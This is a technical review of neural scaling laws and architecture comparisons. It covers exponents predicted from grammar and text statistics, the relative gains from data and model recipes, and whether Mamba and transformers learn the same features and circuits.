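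A transformer has to detect correlations between the last token and other visible tokens. To learn structure ℓ levels up the tree, it relies on a path of 2ℓ + 1 links, because the path goes up the tree and down the other side. It therefore needs a number of examples proportional to m^(2ℓ+1).

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. Once it has learned the synonyms close to the last token, where correlations are strongest, it recognises them everywhere in the text. It can then correlate the last token directly with hidden symbols, which are closer in the tree. Each further level adds one link instead of two, and the number of examples needed is proportional to m^(ℓ+2).

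| Levels learned (ℓ) | Transformer, m = 4 | Convolutional network, m = 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 16 |

To get the actual numbers of examples, we would have to multiply both columns by the same constant, about 21 for a vocabulary of 16 symbols.

Each level learned also reduces the excess loss by a constant factor f, which is m divided by the vocabulary size when symbols split in two. After ℓ levels the excess loss is proportional to f^ℓ. Combining this with the number of examples gives

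transformer: L − E ∝ P^(−log(1/f) / (2 log m))

convolutional network: L − E ∝ P^(−log(1/f) / log m)

The second exponent is exactly twice the first. With m = 4 and 16 symbols, f is ¼ and the exponents are 0.5 and 1.

The experiments matched these slopes for several grammars. Changing the optimiser shifted the transformer's curve sideways without changing its slope. The researchers also trained locally connected networks, which look at the same small windows as a convolutional network but learn separate weights for each position. These kept pace with the convolutional network for the first two steps in the loss, then fell behind and followed a curve shaped like the transformer's. The convolutional network's steeper slope therefore seems to come from sharing weights across positions.

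The convolutional network had a large advantage because its designers knew the tree. It had one layer per level, and its windows exactly matched the groups of symbols in the grammar. English sentences don't divide so regularly, and we can't conclude that convolutional networks would scale better on them. The networks also went through only four stages, which is few for establishing a power law. But the result rules out the claim that data alone determine the exponent for every deep network.

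*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies a version of such a grammar in which the rules at one level have power-law frequencies, proportional to k^(−(a+1)) as in the quantization model. When convolutional networks had to identify the symbol at the top of the tree, their error eventually fell as P^(−a/(1+a)), with the same exponent the quantization model gives for data. When transformers had to predict the next token, the frequencies changed the details of the curve but not its overall exponent, which depended on the hierarchy. If real language resembles this grammar, the quantization model may be wrong about why language models follow their scaling curves, even where it gives roughly the right exponent.

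### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended the argument from correlations to real text. Their theory covers the exponent for data when model size and compute aren't limits. It uses two properties of a text collection, both of which one can measure without looking at a scaling curve:

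- the correlation between two tokens n positions apart, which weakens roughly as n^(−β)
- the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n, which falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ)

With P training tokens, the sampling noise in a correlation is about 1/√P. A network can detect that distant tokens matter only if the correlation exceeds the noise, so the furthest useful distance n* satisfies

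n*^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), which gives n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

If the network makes good use of everything within that distance, the remaining reducible loss comes from what lies beyond it:

L − E ∝ n*^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

More data lowers the loss by letting the network use longer contexts. The assumption about uncertainty is closely related to Hilberg's hypothesis, an older conjecture about the entropy of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) tries to derive both that hypothesis and neural scaling from the power-law distribution of word frequencies, but it doesn't predict the values of the exponents.

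Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ on TinyStories (simple stories written by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset and compared the slopes.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Uncertainty exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
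| Measured, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all datasets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predictions are close, even though no part of the formula was fitted to the learning curves. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and 136 times as much on WikiText. The agreement on TinyStories gets worse as the fit includes larger datasets, and with all twelve included, the fitted exponent only just reaches the predicted range. This may be because the useful distance is approaching the longest context the network can read, where the researchers expect the prediction to fail.

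The researchers appear to have fitted both γ and the learning curves without subtracting an irreducible loss. This omission lowers both exponents, so they could agree and still be too small. The correlations in WikiText also follow one power law at short distances and another at long distances. The prediction uses the one for distances up to about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change with enough data to make longer distances useful.

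In these experiments, the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Modern language models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time, so we don't know whether the same mechanism dominates in these models.

The formula makes no reference to architecture, but it holds only if the network learns quickly enough to use the context within its reach. If the loss from using that context badly falls as P^(−δ), the slower of the two processes determines the overall exponent:

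exponent = min(δ, γ/(2β))

When a network's δ is larger than γ/(2β), the text sets its scaling exponent. A transformer trained on TinyStories met this condition at every context length tested, up to 12 tokens. The researchers expect the condition to fail for shallow networks and for models that store every short phrase separately.

They suggest that many deep architectures, perhaps including state-space models and convolutional networks, could meet the condition. Those that do would have the same exponent on any given dataset, though their coefficients could be very different. The study used Mamba only to check that γ doesn't depend on the model used to estimate it. It doesn't compare Mamba's scaling exponent with the prediction.

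### When should the exponents be equal?

The table gives the condition under which each theory predicts equal exponents, and a result that would count against it.

| Theory | Exponent | Architectures share it if | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimension | 4/d for model size | They represent the data in the same number of dimensions and fit smooth pieces equally well | Two such networks with the same measured d but different exponents |
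| Quantization model | a for model size | They learn skills in the same order, and rare skills cost no more than common ones | Different exponents in networks that meet both conditions |
| Useful context | γ/(2β) for data | They quickly learn to use the context within reach (δ > γ/(2β)) | Different exponents on the same text, although δ is large enough in both networks |

The stronger claim, that the data determine the exponent regardless of architecture, is hard to defend because it conflicts with the grammar experiment, with the wide range of exponents among networks that predict atomic forces and, less certainly, with the LSTM results. The similar slopes of the xLSTM and the transformer are compatible with all three theories, and we can't use them to choose between the theories because nobody has measured d, skill costs or δ for both designs.

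The conditional claims become circular if we call an architecture capable only after seeing that it has the expected exponent, because no experiment could then prove them wrong. The useful-context theory is the easiest to test fairly, because researchers can estimate δ from predictions at short context lengths and separately compare the overall exponent with γ/(2β). A good test would be to train Mamba, an xLSTM and a transformer on increasing amounts of TinyStories. The theory would be wrong if all three had a large enough δ but clearly different exponents. An exponent well above γ/(2β) would also count against the theory, because it would mean that a network can use distant text before correlations between pairs of tokens become detectable, as the convolutional network does in the artificial grammar.

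## How much do data and model design each contribute to performance?

Since 2019, better training data has probably improved small language models more than changes to the transformer have. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer seems to have saved more compute than either, at least in large training runs. These findings come from two experiments with different baselines and measures of performance. A third experiment helps reconcile them by showing that a transformer and a Mamba model with the same loss do about equally well on tests, while models trained on different data can perform very differently.

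### What a given loss is worth

A loss-to-loss curve plots one model family's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. Each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that these curves generally follow a shifted power law:

L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models of this kind, trained on this data, could reach on those two datasets. K and κ are fitted parameters.

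Compute doesn't appear in the formula. To see why, suppose that both losses follow the usual scaling law, so that L_x − E_x = A_x·C^(−a_x) and L_y − E_y = A_y·C^(−a_y). Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives

L_y − E_y = A_y·((L_x − E_x)/A_x)^(a_y/a_x)

so κ is the ratio of the two exponents. Now take a second architecture that needs ten times as much compute to reach every loss. We replace C with C/10 in both equations, C drops out as before, and the curve is exactly the same. Even a disadvantage that grows with scale, like the LSTM's, would leave no trace. Loss-to-loss curves can therefore show what a given loss brings on other tasks, but not how much compute it takes to get there.

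Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Llama transformers and Mamba models with 59 million to 420 million weights. The training datasets were C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and a version of The Pile (which includes scientific papers and code). Including published models of up to 20 billion weights, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints. They then changed the data, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or the architecture while keeping the other two the same, and compared the fitted curves.

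They measured each change by the area between the old and new curves, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Changing the data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, context length or optimiser settings gave 0.02, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for data and 0.01 for architecture.

The table compares a Llama model and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million weights, after training on about 8 billion tokens. The test losses are for the correct answer, given the question. MMLU tests general and professional knowledge.

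| Training data | Loss on that data (Llama, Mamba) | Average test loss (Llama, Mamba) | MMLU loss (Llama, Mamba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90, 2.90 | 4.04, 3.88 | 2.24, 2.14 |
| The Pile | 2.75, 2.75 | 4.68, 4.70 | 4.46, 4.51 |
| C4 | 3.17, 3.17 | 4.78, 4.75 | 5.33, 5.04 |

Training on educational pages instead of C4 more than halves the MMLU loss for both designs, while switching between the designs changes it by at most 6%.

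The architectures still differ slightly. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's average test loss was 0.16 lower than Llama's, and 0.18 lower in a slightly smaller pair of models. But on The Pile, which neither model had trained on, Llama's loss was 2% to 4% lower at both sizes. That gap disappeared when both models trained on The Pile. The two designs seem to generalise a little differently to unfamiliar text.

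Mayilvahanan and colleagues go too far in thinking it unlikely that other architectures would change the curves much. They reason that Llama, GPT and Mamba represent the dominant designs, but Tay and colleagues had found that an MLP-Mixer with the same loss as a transformer scored almost 20 points lower on SuperGLUE after further training. The tests in the newer study are also short questions, so they don't measure recall of details from a long document, the task on which purely recurrent networks do worst.

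A model's loss can also fall smoothly on a task that the model can't do. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the loss of the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu fell along a power law, but their accuracy never rose above chance.

### Model recipes crossed with datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 measured the contributions of data and model design on the same scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo 2, and each included the optimiser, weight initialisation and learning-rate schedule as well as the architecture. The researchers trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10^18 operations each, and measured scaling curves from 10^17 to 10^19 operations.

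The researchers compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would be an unfair measure because each model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. To get a compute multiplier, they took the 2019 baseline's score at a given compute budget, found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or dataset reached that score, and divided the first budget by the second.

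At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. These multipliers correspond to gains of 51% a year from data and 24% a year from recipes.

The researchers also asked whether a better recipe helps more with some datasets than with others. They fitted the scores with a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

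Adding a separate effect for each dataset and each recipe accounts for 88% of the variance in the 49 scores, so a better dataset adds roughly the same number of points to an old recipe as to a new one. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was trained only once.

However, the compute savings don't simply multiply. The researchers put the joint gain from the newest recipe and dataset at 57% a year, or a factor of about 15 over six years, while multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44. The gains in test points can still add up, because a point on the test doesn't correspond to a fixed factor of compute.

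The factor of 12.0 also depends on the test. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, consists of text chosen by a filter trained to predict what will improve a model's performance, while the 2019 dataset contains web pages that Reddit users linked to. The Pile did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because its scientific papers, code and legal opinions help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A programming test might rank the datasets differently.

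Data quality may matter less in large models. The researchers suggest that a small network has little capacity to waste on useless text, while a large one can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Strict filtering could also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets differed in compute efficiency by at most a factor of 3. Its authors claimed a factor of 10 for their own new dataset, though.

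All seven recipes are transformers, so the factor of 3.7 measures six years of refinements to one architecture and its training, not how much attention improved on recurrence.

### Why a compute multiplier can undervalue model design

The researchers who ran the 2026 experiment argue, as *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* does, that work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. The obstacles to using more compute that they list include unstable training signals, running out of memory, and slow communication between processors.

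A compute multiplier can miss this contribution because it compares two designs at a scale where both work. If an old recipe trains well at 10^19 operations but breaks down at 10^24, a comparison at 10^19 shows only a modest difference. At 10^24, the old recipe can't match the new one's performance with any amount of compute, so the multiplier is effectively infinite.

Some improvements don't reduce the number of operations. FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that makes better use of a graphics processor, leaves that number unchanged, so its multiplier in operations is 1. Yet it apparently made some training setups three times as fast, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Byrnes also describes variants of attention that store less information per token. The first made long texts practical but worsened the model's predictions, and later ones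 recovered most of the loss. An experiment with texts of 2,048 tokens shows little of the benefit of such changes.

Keeping processors busy also takes constant work as clusters grow. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published figures for the share of the hardware's theoretical speed that training runs achieved. A run on a single processor in 2019 reached 30%, and Llama 3.1, trained on 16,000 processors in 2024, reached 38% to 43%. Efficiency by this measure improved little in those five years, but without new software the larger cluster would probably have wasted most of its capacity.

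This argument is plausible, but the 2026 experiment doesn't test it, since its largest runs used only 10^19 operations. Even at that scale, training with the GPT-3 recipe was sometimes unstable on The Pile, which hints at the problem. A direct test would be to train a model using the 2019 recipe with 10^22 operations or more and see whether the recipe fails. Also, only some of this work counts as architecture. FlashAttention, for example, changes how the processor carries out the network's computation but not the computation itself.

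### How much came from replacing the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues started from an older baseline, the LSTM. They divide their extrapolated gain of 3,360 times at the 2023 compute level as follows:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Smaller improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
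| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are in logarithms, because the factors multiply. The transformer's share, for example, is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%.

The second row comes from a correction to earlier advice about scaling. Under the rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. The estimated saving assumes that developers had followed the old rule until then, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

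The factor of 352 depends on the long extrapolation of the LSTM's curve, but even if it is correct, 72% is the transformer's share of a total that excludes gains from data. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with different datasets, and they left out published estimates of the gain from data because they considered them too uncertain. Their calculation therefore can't show how much data contributed.

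Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the gain between 2012 and 2023. They list better data as one possible reason for the difference, along with newer tokenizers, other innovations and errors in the fitted exponents.

### How the baseline decides the answer

Architecture dominates in one result and data in the other, so the two seem to contradict each other. Suppose for illustration that both sets of figures are correct and can be combined, with a factor of 12 for data. The share attributed to each change then depends on the baseline we measure from.

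| Source of the gain | Starting from an LSTM | Starting from a 2020 transformer | Starting from a transformer with well-balanced size and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (352) | 55% | – | – |
| Balance of size and data (3.7) | 12% | 28% | – |
| Smaller model improvements (2.6) | 9% | 20% | 28% |
| Better data (12) | 23% | 52% | 72% |

Data's share rises from 23% to 72% even though the factors stay the same. The 2026 experiment is closest to the last column, because it started with GPT-2's transformer and used the best balance of model size and data for every recipe. These percentages are only illustrative, since the factors come from different scales and performance measures.

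The LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all their model-side changes together give a gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 operations and 3,360-fold at the 2023 compute level. By their fits, a transformer would need about 50 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^19 operations. If the 2026 experiment had included an LSTM, it might therefore have shown a larger gain from architecture than from data, even at its modest budget, but nobody has run this comparison.

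The apparent contributions of data and architecture also depend on how performance is measured. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed dataset, and Byrnes points out that better training data improve this loss only slightly. The 2026 experiment measured test scores. Architecture affects how efficiently training turns compute into a lower loss. The loss-to-loss curves show that the data mostly determine how much that lower loss improves test results, so a study that measures only loss misses most of this effect.

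The choice of baseline can even determine whether efficiency seems to improve. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Measured against an LSTM, the model's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. There is no apparent improvement when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model is always twice as efficient.

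### Estimates from released models

Researchers have also tried to estimate the rate of progress from released models. Anson Ho, who led the study that produced the estimate of 22,000, reviewed this evidence in a 2026 post for the research group Epoch AI. His best guess, which includes gains from training after the initial text-prediction stage, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. He gives a wide range, from 2 to 50.

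If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds it hard to believe that differences in design could account for so much. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts layers and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but it is still a transformer. He therefore thinks that better data and a few designs whose advantage grows with scale both played an important role.

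Ho has doubts about both explanations. The strongest evidence for data comes from synthetic text and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

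The evidence for designs whose benefits grow with scale comes mainly from small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's post uses an earlier version of their paper, which reported a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that improve with scale.

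Byrnes gives a lower estimate for model design. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures, optimisers and similar changes have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts longer contexts, hardware-specific software, data and new kinds of training separately. He warns that he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert on the subject.

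As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times the $73 it costs to train nanochat. Byrnes suggests that this difference could come from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for better data. The individual factors are guesses, but the 2026 experiment later measured factors of 3.7 for model recipes and 12.0 for data over nearly the same period. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, as one might expect, because both start from GPT-2 and use test scores.

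The effects of data and design are rarely this easy to separate in released models. The commenter who collected the hardware figures also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of their compute, without distillation or synthetic data. He took this as evidence for better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Since the models differ in both data and design, their scores can't show how much each contributed.

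The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in 2024, avoids this problem by keeping the data fixed. Participants try to train a GPT-2-sized model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size fixed, much faster than the factor of 1.24 a year for recipes in the 2026 experiment. One likely reason is that participants can tune every detail for one small model and one dataset, whereas most of the published recipes were meant for larger models.

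## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Small language models with different architectures seem to learn largely the same features when they train on the same text. In the most careful comparison, a transformer's features had almost as close counterparts in Mamba as in a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. However, the closest matches are mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word. The two designs also don't always produce the same behaviour by the same steps. There is much less evidence about complex features and large models.

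### The universality claim

The idea that different architectures learn the same features comes from research on image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which they called universality. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image network learns filters for edges. Olah and colleagues found two less obvious features in later layers of four different networks: detectors for curves and detectors for boundaries between finely patterned and smooth areas.

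They described this evidence as anecdotal. All four networks are also convolutional, meaning they build features from the same basic operation, so the result is weak evidence about what a different kind of network would learn.

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* that the layers of a vision transformer resemble one another more than those of a convolutional network do. Attention can combine information from the whole image in early layers, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small area. The transformer's residual connections also carry features strongly from lower layers to higher ones. Despite these differences in organisation, the two networks could still contain many of the same features at different depths. Checking this requires a way to compare features one by one.

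### How to extract and match features

Comparing individual neurons doesn't work well, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in the space of activations, one for each feature.

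A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small second network that trains on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector x, it computes a strength for each feature i:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_F·d_F

Training adjusts w, b and d to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

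|x − x̂|² + λ·(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_F)

The number of features F is much larger than the number of entries in x, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the method can't reliably separate two features that always occur together, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

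To match features across two models, researchers run the same text through both and correlate the strengths token by token. Here is an invented example with one transformer feature and two candidates from Mamba:

| | Anna | arrives | in | June | or | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mamba feature 1 (months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mamba feature 2 (capitalised words) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

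The Pearson correlation uses each value's deviation from its row's average. For the transformer feature, the average is 1 and the deviations are −1, −1, −1, 3, −1 and 1. For Mamba feature 1 they are −1, −1, −1, 2, −1 and 2. We multiply the deviations in pairs, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares:

12 / √(14 × 12) = 0.93

The same calculation for Mamba feature 2 gives 9 / √(14 × 13.5) = 0.65, so feature 1 is the match. Multiplying all of one model's strengths by ten would change neither score, so the method can compare models whose activations differ in size.

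The second score is high even though the feature has a different meaning, because Anna is the only capitalised word here that isn't a month. More text with more names would lower the score. Olah and colleagues had warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might correlate strongly and still be different features.

### Mamba compared with a transformer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. Both models were trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of each model, which gave about 295,000 features for Pythia. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature in any layer that correlated best with it.

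Even two identical models would be unlikely to get a perfect score of 1, because training an autoencoder is partly random. Wang and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons, along with one that used neurons instead of autoencoder features.

| What they compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.76 |
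| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Mamba, using neurons | Near zero |

Randomness in the autoencoders lowers the matching score by 0.19, retraining the transformer lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Over 60% of Pythia's features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so the counterpart of a feature in Pythia's layer 6 was usually around layer 12 in Mamba. The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, and got similar but slightly lower scores.

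Even with an average difference of 0.02, there could be a group of features that only one architecture has. If 2.6% of Pythia's features, or nearly 8,000, had no counterpart at all in Mamba and the rest matched as well as in the second Pythia, the average would also fall from 0.76 to 0.74. The measured change was between −0.22 and +0.14 for 90% of features and outside that range for the other 29,000 or so.

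The comparison slightly favors Mamba, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12, and the best match from a larger set tends to score higher. The extra candidates probably aren't the main reason for the high scores, since scores were even higher when Wang and colleagues searched for Pythia features that match Mamba's, with fewer candidates to choose from. They attribute this increase to Mamba having more layers of simple features. With only one retrained Pythia, we can't tell whether a gap of 0.02 is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

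Both models were also trained on the same data, so the experiment shows that changing the architecture made little difference to the features. It can't show whether changing the data would have made a bigger difference.

### Are the matches mostly simple features?

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues found that the features in these pairs typically respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. We should expect such matches from almost any architecture, because the identity of the current token is part of the input and the network only has to preserve it.

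More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the ten examples that activated it most, and simpler features had higher correlations.

They address this problem by subtracting each feature's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba. A simple feature matches well in both, so the effect of its simplicity cancels out. This makes the comparison with the second Pythia more trustworthy than the raw 0.74. But simple features almost necessarily have a difference near zero, which pulls the average difference towards zero. The average among complex features alone would be a harder test.

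A feature can lack a match because of how the autoencoders were trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and just 30% of the features were shared. The type of autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used was more stable, which fits their score of 0.81. Still, a missing match is weak evidence that a model lacks the feature.

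Some unmatched features may be real rather than noise. Working from a few examples, GPT-4o rated most of those with correlations below 0.2 as uninterpretable, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these may come from noise in training. However, GPT-4o might also fail to interpret a real feature that is unique to one architecture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders capture only some of a model's features and that the rare ones the autoencoders miss may differ between models.

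A more recent paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), makes a much stronger claim on weaker evidence. It reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with features of a 70-million-weight Pythia. The researchers scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is, and counted any score above 0.35 as aligned. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, none of which exceeded 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they share only about 520 of those tokens. Two unrelated features, each active on half of all tokens, would score 0.33 by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they have no chance baseline.

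They also describe a Mamba feature that responds to a mixture of web addresses, school grades and timestamps, while its closest Pythia counterpart responds only to line breaks after timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated things. But their Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 features, compared with 32,768 for Pythia's, and having fewer features could cause the same mixing.

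### How each design continues a repeated pattern

Two networks can have the same feature and compute it differently. The best-studied example is induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, if "Marie" appears again after "Marie Curie", the model predicts "Curie". Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba does this and compared it with the known circuit in transformers.

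| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link A with B | An attention head copies information about A to B's position | A short convolution combines A and B one position after B |
| Store the pair | As a key and value at B's position | In the memory of one layer |
| Retrieve B at the second A | A second attention head finds the position that follows an earlier A and copies B | The second A queries the memory |

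Each Mamba layer has a short convolution that mixes the current token with the three before it. To find out which parts of the model matter, the researchers ran Mamba on a text with a different token in place of B, copied part of that run's activations into the original run, and measured how much the score for B fell. Replacing layer 17's memory lowered the score by 8 to 10. The scores are logarithmic, so a drop of 8 divides the odds of B by about 3,000. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and the other layers mostly had little. Within layer 17, replacing the convolution's output at B's position had almost no effect, but replacing it one position later had a very large effect.

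Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same algorithm. That is a fair description of the three steps in the table, but the models use different components and combine A and B in different places. The researchers don't know what causes Mamba's one-token delay, which they also saw in an early test on sentences where the model has to identify who receives an object.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar task in small models trained from scratch. Each text listed 32 pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then repeated one letter, and the model had to give its number. The researchers replaced the letter in the relevant pair, so that the model no longer gave the right number, and then restored the original activations at one position to see if the right number came back.

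Restoring the number's position brought the probability of the correct answer back to 100% in the transformer, but in Mamba it stayed around 5%. Tests inside the Mamba layer showed that the short convolution usually moves the information one position, to the letter after the number, which is the delay Wang and colleagues had found. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives a similar circuit in theory, in which the convolution pairs each token with the previous one and the memory stores the pairs.

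Some recurrent models solved these tasks the way the transformer did. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a recurrent form of attention, also stored the pair at the number's position and reached 99%. Mamba reached 90% with its convolution and failed without it. On a second task, where related items weren't always next to each other, Mamba without the convolution learned the transformer's two-layer method. The circuit a model learns therefore depends on the task and on small components such as convolutions, as well as on the type of sequence mixing. Arora and colleagues tested only artificial tasks, and note that they would need to extend the analysis to real language models.

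Some evidence also comes from language models. According to *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), Bick and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers and state-space models look up information in a similar way. In a list with lines such as "scallops:50", some parts of the network gather each line's contents into the line break at its end, and other parts then find the line break that matches the question. Transformers do this explicitly with attention, while state-space models approximate it.

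Hybrids divide this work between their layers. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that in two hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, retrieval fails completely without attention and the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. Keeping as few as 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds a larger role for the recurrent layers in hybrids with linear attention, a recurrent form of attention. The ordinary attention layers still do the retrieving, but the recurrent layers carry the information about what to look for and help build the query. The circuit a component learns therefore also depends on the rest of the network, since recurrent layers can learn retrieval when there is no attention but leave most of it to attention layers when they are present.

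### Dictionaries trained on several models at once

Instead of matching features afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on several models together. A crosscoder does this for two models, A and B. It combines their activations for the same text into a single list of strengths f_i, and rebuilds each model's activations from that list with separate directions:

x̂_A = Σ f_i·d_i^A and x̂_B = Σ f_i·d_i^B

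Both models use feature i if d_i^A and d_i^B are about the same length, and only model A uses it if d_i^B is close to zero.

This procedure favors shared features. Suppose a shared feature would lower the reconstruction error by one unit in each model, or two in total. A feature that exists only in A has to lower A's error by more than two units to take the same place in the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) confirmed this bias in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Of 2,048 concepts, 102 existed in only one model, and every type of crosscoder learned these later than the shared ones.

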